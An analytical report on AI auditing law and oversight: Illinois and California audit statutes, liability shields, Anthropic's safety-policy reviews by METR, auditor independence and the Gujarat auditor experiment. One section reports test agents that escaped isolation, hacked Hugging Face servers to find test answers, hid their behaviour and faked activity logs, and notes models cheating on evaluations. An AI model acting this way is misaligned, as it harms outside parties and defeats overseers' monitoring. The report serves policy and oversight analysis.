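The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit, publish a required document or follow the company's own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest that the audit duty covers. For the largest developers it is a much smaller share, so the publicity may worry them more than the fine.

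An unfavorable audit report isn't itself a violation, but it could lead the Attorney General to discover one. Private citizens can't sue for breaches of the Act, but they keep any rights they already had under other laws.

### California's auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which concerns expert auditors, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, which concerns all AI auditors who do a certain kind of work. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor that supported both bills, called them complementary.

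Both laws use the term *covered AI audit* for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of the controls Brackwell uses to follow its framework would be covered.

A test of how well Pellworth's tool ranks nurses would probably not count as an audit under California's definition, unless some California law required the tool to rank them well. The definition is about controls, and the senior nurses who judge 400 past applications are examining results. California is thus building a system for recognising auditors who check compliance, and people who measure performance can mostly work outside it.

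SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an *independent verification organization*, or IVO. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods
- whether its staff have enough technical expertise
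- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

Applicants also have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. This requirement concerns adequacy and performance more directly than anything in the definition of a covered audit. An IVO needs to know how to assess whether a system is dangerous, even if a client hires it only to check paperwork. Under SB 813, an IVO can also register with the agency without auditing compliance with state law, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of an IVO as a kind of AI auditor.

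The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after misrepresentations in an audit report. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and any changes in its governance or funding. It doesn't have to report how many companies it assessed or how many did badly, so legislators could read several years of these reports without learning whether the assessed systems had become safer.

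AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must disclose their certifications, the laws under which they audit, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but they don't have to pass an examination before registering. Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation, and the registry must include a statement that California doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

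The law requires registered auditors to use competent people, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants can satisfy several requirements by following their own profession's rules.

A registered auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This is valuable because a reader should be able to see, for instance, that the client withheld its training data. The auditor must also suggest how to fix each deficiency where appropriate, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to do. Suggestions help the client, but an auditor that returns the following year may be inclined to approve measures it suggested.

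The report goes to the company that was audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. The laws of the two states compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit | The state can designate expert auditors as IVOs | Auditors must register before doing covered AI audits |
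| Date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, if it is large | No | No |
| Who must receive information? | The public and state officials, with redactions | The agency and the legislature, about the IVO's methods | The audited company |

SB 813 expressly allows companies to build, release and run AI systems in California without an IVO or a covered audit. Demand for either will have to come from other laws, customers, or developers who expect to benefit.

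### Should certification protect a developer in court?

SB 813, as McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given certified developers a shield against liability if their systems later caused harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a later version that would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced ones would have gone substantially beyond it.

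The enacted law has no commission, no advanced standards and no shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it makes the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the court its audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit was too narrow or that the developer ignored its findings. The wording mentions only that an audit was performed, not whether the company did well in it.

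There is a good case for offering developers more than this. A voluntary audit costs money, gives outsiders access to secrets and creates a written list of faults that an opposing lawyer may later find, so a cautious company might decide it is safer not to have one. A legal shield would reduce that risk, and a state could use it to persuade developers to accept stricter criteria than it could impose by law. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do, rather than having a jury decide what counted as reasonable care after the harm has occurred.

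But a shield matters only when a certified system has harmed someone. In the earlier example of 1,000 hiring tools, 160 performed badly, and 92 of those had passed the audit. A complete shield would protect the vendors of more than half of the bad tools. Even a perfect compliance audit would pass 80 of them. The harm would fall on people who had no say in the criteria or the choice of certifier.

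A shield can also discourage safety measures that the criteria don't mention. Suppose that Brackwell faces a 2% chance this year of causing $1 billion of harm, and that an extra safeguard costing $2 million would halve the chance. The safeguard isn't part of the certification criteria. Without an audit, Brackwell would have an 80% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit, so its expected liability is

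0.02 × 0.80 × $1 billion = $16 million.

If an audit counts only as evidence, suppose it reduces the chance of losing to 60%.

| Legal rule | Expected liability without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Audit counts as evidence | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Audit gives a complete shield | $0 | $0 | $0 |

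Under either of the first two rules, the safeguard would save Brackwell more than the $2 million it costs. Under the shield, it would save nothing, so Brackwell would need another reason to buy it, such as its reputation.

On the same figures, the enacted rule gives a company less reason to have an audit than a shield would. A company that already has the safeguard would pay at most $2 million for an audit that counts as evidence, since the audit reduces its expected liability from $8 million to $6 million. A shield would be worth $10 million to it, because it would avoid the liability and could also stop paying for the safeguard. If a thorough audit costs $3 million, the company would have one only in return for a shield.

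As a middle option, legislators could have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise, much as European authorities have to show that a system built to a harmonised standard breaks the law. An injured person who can't see the developer's records would still struggle to prove this. Legislators could also make the protection depend on better evidence, such as an adequacy review or an independent test of the risk that led to the harm.

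A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by European safety and security rules or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This could spare companies duplicate rules, but agreeing to be bound by a rule is weaker evidence of compliance than an audit that finds the company follows it.

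The enacted California rule seems the better choice for now. Nobody yet knows how well IVOs will work or how closely their findings will match actual harm. If certified developers cause much less harm than others, the legislature could strengthen the protection later. Removing protection that companies had relied on would be harder. But because the incentive is weak, few developers may volunteer, which would leave California with little evidence for its decision.

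### Who wanted these laws

Developers' attitudes to compulsory audits have shifted. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual third-party audits of leading AI companies. OpenAI's leadership had opposed the bill. Wiener's compromise bill, SB 53, left the audits out. By 2026, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois law, including its audit requirement. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have also called for a stronger SB 53.

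The two companies' approval is some evidence that the Illinois audit is workable. It may also reflect the discretion the law gives them, since they write their own thresholds and can redact the results.

In *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, Illinois House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch argued that the law combined technological progress with "real transparency and accountability". Pritzker said Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret their opposition, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

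Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study, and bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress. A federal law could replace much of the Illinois Act without overriding it, because the Act lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits that cover the reporting of serious incidents, a subject the Act doesn't clearly require its own audits to cover.

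### The 2026 break-ins as a test of the law

Days after Pritzker signed the Act, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

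The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after its investigators discovered it.

The Illinois Act wasn't in force, but its definition of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report to the state within 72 hours, is the same as California's and New York's. It has four alternatives:

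| Reportable incident | The OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human direction, but the damage was far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, for lack of an injury |
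| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident therefore depends on the last row. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the incident had caused limited financial harm and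 no injuries.

Later evidence strengthens the case that deception occurred. OpenAI's August technical report disclosed that some agents had tried to conceal their behavior (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs that the developer relies on comes close to the plain meaning of deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring.

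The argument about risk is less settled. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot", and agents that can take over one company's servers without instructions could presumably attack a hospital's. A developer's lawyer could still make a respectable argument for not reporting it. The agents were after test answers, and developers might have to report most new models if every sign of greater hacking ability counted as materially increased catastrophic risk.

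At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have had the evidence of concealment. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

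Other cases that summer fit the definition even less well. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment. A model that gets internet access through such a mistake doesn't need to deceive its developer. The developer would not have to report the resulting break-ins, however many companies they affected, unless the model deceived its developer, someone was injured or the damage reached the catastrophic threshold.

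Arnold and Llerena object that officials need information about an incident to judge whether it involved deception or points to a larger danger, but the law requires a report only if those things are already true. They want developers to report unexpected events that reveal security failures or advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, even when nobody has been harmed. The extra work would be modest, since the existing laws require little more than a date, a reason and a short description. Their argument is persuasive, although regulators would need enough staff to read the additional reports.

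The annual audit could catch some of what incident reporting misses. An Illinois developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. If a company's framework required staff to pass such observations on to the leaders handling incidents, an auditor could report a failure to do so as a material deviation. Without that requirement, the company might still have substantially complied, and the auditor could raise the problem only as a weakness in its internal controls.

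Statutory auditors would also have a firmer right to information. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior over 18 days, on the understanding that they would not examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. An auditor under the Illinois Act could request any material reasonably necessary to check whether the company had followed its framework over the whole year. The auditor would be well placed to find out who at the company knew what in May, but would have no duty to work out what the agents might do next.

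## Outside reviews of a developer's own safety policy

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and California won't require any. In the meantime, a frontier developer can let outsiders check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer then chooses the criteria, the reviewer, the evidence and how much to publish.

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues described how a company could arrange a compliance review of its safety framework. The reviews of Anthropic that METR has published since then mostly assess adequacy, meaning whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support its conclusions about risk.

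### Choices in designing a compliance review

No single kind of firm has all the skills the work needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long done compliance reviews and handled confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Firms that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology, but as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm could subcontract to an evaluation firm.

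The reviewer's access matters at least as much. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Suppose Brackwell, the hypothetical developer, promises that outside experts will examine any model that scores above 60% on its biology test.

| Kind of information | Examples | What a reviewer might learn at Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | A named manager is responsible for calling in the experts |
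| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports | A report records a score of 57%, so nobody called them |
| Operational | Staff interviews, watching people work | Engineers ran the test three times and reported the lowest score |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the model | The reviewer reruns the test and gets 64% |

A reviewer with only the first two kinds of access would probably find that Brackwell had complied. But wider access takes more staff time and creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear their managers, their colleagues or a lawsuit.

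The company also has to decide what to publish and what happens if it fails. It could keep the review secret, acknowledge that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It could carry on regardless of the findings, or promise in advance to delay a release until it complies. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into packages, of which these are the least and most demanding:

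| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists |
| Information | Structural only | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a detailed set of controls |
| Publication | Acknowledge the review | Publish a summary and give key stakeholders the details privately |
| After a failure | No delay | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
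| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist version, Brackwell could truthfully announce that it had undergone an independent review even if the reviewers were accountants who read only its organisation charts and gave it a bad result. Even the comprehensive version doesn't require Brackwell to fix every fault before a release. Homewood and colleagues considered delaying releases until full compliance, but thought this would be costly and could make employees less willing to support reviews.

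Yearly reviews give outsiders some assurance that checking will continue, but staff may behave better only when a review is due. A company could instead tie reviews to new models, so that staff are most careful just before a release. It would then have to accept that the review might delay the release.

### Turning a promise into controls

A reviewer can grade compliance with a framework's commitments as written, which makes the result easy to compare with the published policy. But two reviewers may disagree about what a vague commitment requires. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate the commitments into specific controls before the review, and the reviewer then tests a random selection of those controls.

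This method suits the commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to maintain a process through which staff can report possible breaches of the policy. The left-hand column below summarises parts of that commitment, and the controls and tests are invented.

| Anthropic's commitment | Possible control | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can report anonymously | The form records nothing that identifies the sender | Send a test report and examine what the recipient can see |
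| At least one recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | The company updates the list of recipients whenever one changes jobs | Compare the list with the organisation chart |
| The company investigates promptly | An investigator starts within five working days | Compare the dates on a random sample of reports |
| The board receives quarterly updates, including on reports that weren't substantiated | Each update accounts for every report in the log | Match four updates against the log |
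| The company protects reporters from retaliation | A manager from another team approves any dismissal of a reporter within a year | Read the personnel files and interview reporters privately |

How a control defines "promptly" can decide whether Anthropic passes. If an investigator took 15 working days to start, Anthropic would fail the control in the table but pass one that allowed 20 days, even though the public policy would be the same. The people who write the controls can therefore make a policy stricter or weaker without amending it, so readers of a review need to see the controls as well as the result.

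Some commitments are worded as options, so a company can't break them. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such options with conditions, for example by stating when they will consult outside experts. A reviewer could then check whether the condition arose and what the company did.

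Anthropic could also pass most of these tests in a year when nobody reported anything. Staff may have had nothing to report, or they may not have trusted the reporting process. The reviewer couldn't tell which from the log, and would have to interview people who never used the process.

### What Anthropic has promised

By May 2025, Anthropic had committed to third-party compliance reviews, and it kept that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4, which use the same wording, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

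The policy doesn't specify which commitments are the main ones, require Anthropic to publish the review's result, or make a release depend on it. The review is yearly, as in the comprehensive package, but like the minimalist package it doesn't require any delay.

Version 3.0 also introduced *Risk Reports*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, it describes the catastrophic risks its models could pose and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. External reviewers of a Risk Report have to judge:

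- whether it contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong the reasoning is
- whether they disagree with any key claim
- what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks
- whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and whether they conceal anything that matters to a disagreement.

This is much closer to an adequacy review. A reviewer can accept that Anthropic followed every procedure and still conclude that its case for safety is weak.

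Under the policy, Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of the board receiving it, redacting only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering their questions. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to giving them access to staff, logs or models.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and is also "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A report on an extremely capable model would not require a review if it weren't significantly redacted, and neither would a heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold.

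Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and it has changed the definition. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally grows ninefold in a year would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

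Anthropic also clarified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without meeting the second test, if progress from other sources slowed enough to keep the overall rate constant. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which may not be happening if the overall rate is constant. But the change also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic must obtain a review.

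Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, regardless of the threshold. It has had this power since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026. The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when the report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

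### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum by having METR review several reports. The series began in October 2025 with a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described it as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. Four more reviews followed in 2026:

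| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction. METR reworded one minor point |
| May | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | Unpublished evidence, including the questions in a staff survey | Veto and redaction. No redactions |
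| October | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the report | Veto and redaction. No redactions |
| November | Automated research, in the August Risk Report | The private report and extensive other unpublished data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak, partly because the model might behave better when it recognises a test. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and the previous model in five, but the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed.

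METR also examined the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It found that publishing them would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR released its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

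The May review best shows why reviewing a company's reasoning differs from checking that it followed its procedures. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

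Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five employees had first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify before reporting this result. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

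METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had published a Risk Report with the required sections could easily have missed that problem.

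The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), was relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements determine which of the policy's duties apply, so it is useful for someone outside the company to make them too.

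Access is likely to improve further. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. These arrangements go well beyond what version 3.4 requires, so Anthropic could end them without breaking that policy.

### Commitments at other developers

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues identified only Anthropic and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, as having committed to compliance reviews of their frameworks. OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls, which are narrower and might not show whether it had tested a model as its framework required. Homewood and colleagues reported no comparable commitment by Google DeepMind, but mentioned its internal AGI Safety Council as a body that could receive a reviewer's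 findings. Any of these companies may have changed its policy since.

OpenAI and Google, along with Anthropic and Meta, have taken part in at least one outside assessment, a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, not whether each company had kept its own promises.

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 made a broader pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet a pledge worded this way by having an outside evaluator test its models, without letting anyone check whether it complies with its own safety framework.

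### Can a company pass by changing its own rules?

A developer that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet, or relax them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's record gives some support to this concern. In October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including completing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the change also made the same lapse much less likely to recur.

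The 2026 rewrite changed a far more important promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't provide such measures. A reviewer applying version 3.0 would have no reason to record a breach if Anthropic went ahead without them.

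Changes to a threshold can be harder to judge. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel biological or chemical weapons. By version 3.4, a model met the threshold only if it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may give such actors significant help, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold.

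Anthropic's revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, so it looks as if the company changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But the revision also made the threshold easier to reach in another respect, because the old one applied to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with effects comparable to the pandemic's. Anthropic said the revision better reflected the threat it was worried about.

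The main reply is that public criteria still constrain a company, because outsiders can see when it changes them. Anthropic keeps old versions online and publishes a log of changes. Its board must approve amendments after consulting the Trust. Risk Reports must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. The public learned about the 133 million chats in The Next Web's headline from Anthropic's own disclosure.

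Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Critics would have had little basis for holding him to account without the published text.

Strict criteria can make a company less honest. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop development, so it had a reason not to declare this. Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to change the policy openly than to keep a promise it wouldn't have followed. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

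The reply is persuasive for promises that are easy to keep. A company gains little by abandoning an anonymous reporting process, and would look bad if it did. The reply is weaker where keeping a promise might mean giving up the lead to a competitor. Anthropic knew that many people relied on its commitment to pause, and dropped it anyway. The law may not hold the company to such promises either, because the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

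A compliance reviewer could make it harder for a developer to quietly weaken its policy by checking releases against both the old and new versions. In the earlier example, Brackwell raised its biology threshold to 70% and released a model that had scored 63%. The reviewer would report that the release complied with the new policy but would have required outside experts under the old one. Brackwell could still explain why the new threshold was better, but it couldn't claim that its standards hadn't changed that year.

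## What makes a checker independent

A reviewer who reports that Brackwell's latest release would have broken its old policy gives Brackwell bad publicity. Brackwell chose and pays the reviewer, and can hire someone else next year. Illinois requires an "independent" audit, but the Act's definitions don't include the word.

### Four parts of independence

An auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to separate four things:

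- no financial stake, meaning that the auditor doesn't own part of the company or earn more from a good result
- no organisational tie, meaning that the auditor doesn't work for the company, hasn't recently done so, and isn't judging its own work
- freedom of judgement, meaning that the auditor chooses the methods and reaches its own conclusions
- freedom to report, meaning that the auditor can tell the people who rely on the audit what it found and what it couldn't examine.

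Suppose Brackwell is considering three auditors. An accounting firm would charge a fixed fee. A consultancy would also charge a fixed fee, but last year it sold Brackwell advice on its safety controls. A nonprofit laboratory would take no money, but would see only the records Brackwell chose to show it.

| | Financial stake | Organisational tie | Judgement | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | It wants Brackwell to rehire it | None | Free on paper | Depends on the contract |
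| Consultancy | It wants more audits and more advisory work | It would be judging controls it helped to design | Free on paper, but criticism would reflect on its own advice | Depends on the contract |
| Nonprofit | None | None | Limited by Brackwell's choice of evidence | Depends on whether it may publish the gaps |

The accounting firm has a financial reason to avoid an unwelcome report, which is easy to miss because nobody has offered it anything for a good one. If the firm charges $2 million a year for the audit, keeps a quarter of that as profit, and hopes for four more years of work, an unwelcome report puts $2 million of future profit at risk.

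The nonprofit's case is harder to classify. Limited access is partly a problem of evidence, and an honest auditor can deal with it by writing "we asked for the raw test results and did not receive them". It becomes a problem of independence when Brackwell can also stop the auditor from publishing that sentence. This is why it mattered that Anthropic could veto the text of METR's October review but not its November one.

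### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, western India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

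The system had many safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. Each team of four needed degrees in specified subjects and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Audit prices were suspiciously low. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800 to carry out, but plants reported paying about $480 on average. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200, which was too little to cover all the measurements.

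The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need such an audit. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random and changed four things for those plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
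3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions in both groups.

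Under the old system, auditors' reports were often made up. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even when the true number would have pleased the client.

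The table gives the shares for all pollutants together, calculated from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. A five-point gap remained, so some auditors still misreported their figures.

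About six months after the last audit, the researchers also measured pollution at the plants in both groups, whether or not they had submitted reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because of a fall in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

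The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants responded when an honest report was likely to lead to punishment, and the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

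### How much was due to payment?

The Gujarat experiment doesn't establish that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors, though people often cite it as proof. Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms together, so the effect of changing who pays can't be separated from the rest. Payment itself changed in several ways: the money came from a different source, the fee nearly doubled, and auditors earned a bonus for accuracy in the second year.

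In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. The reforms therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone can't explain the result either, because a firm could have spent that income on better work for all its clients.

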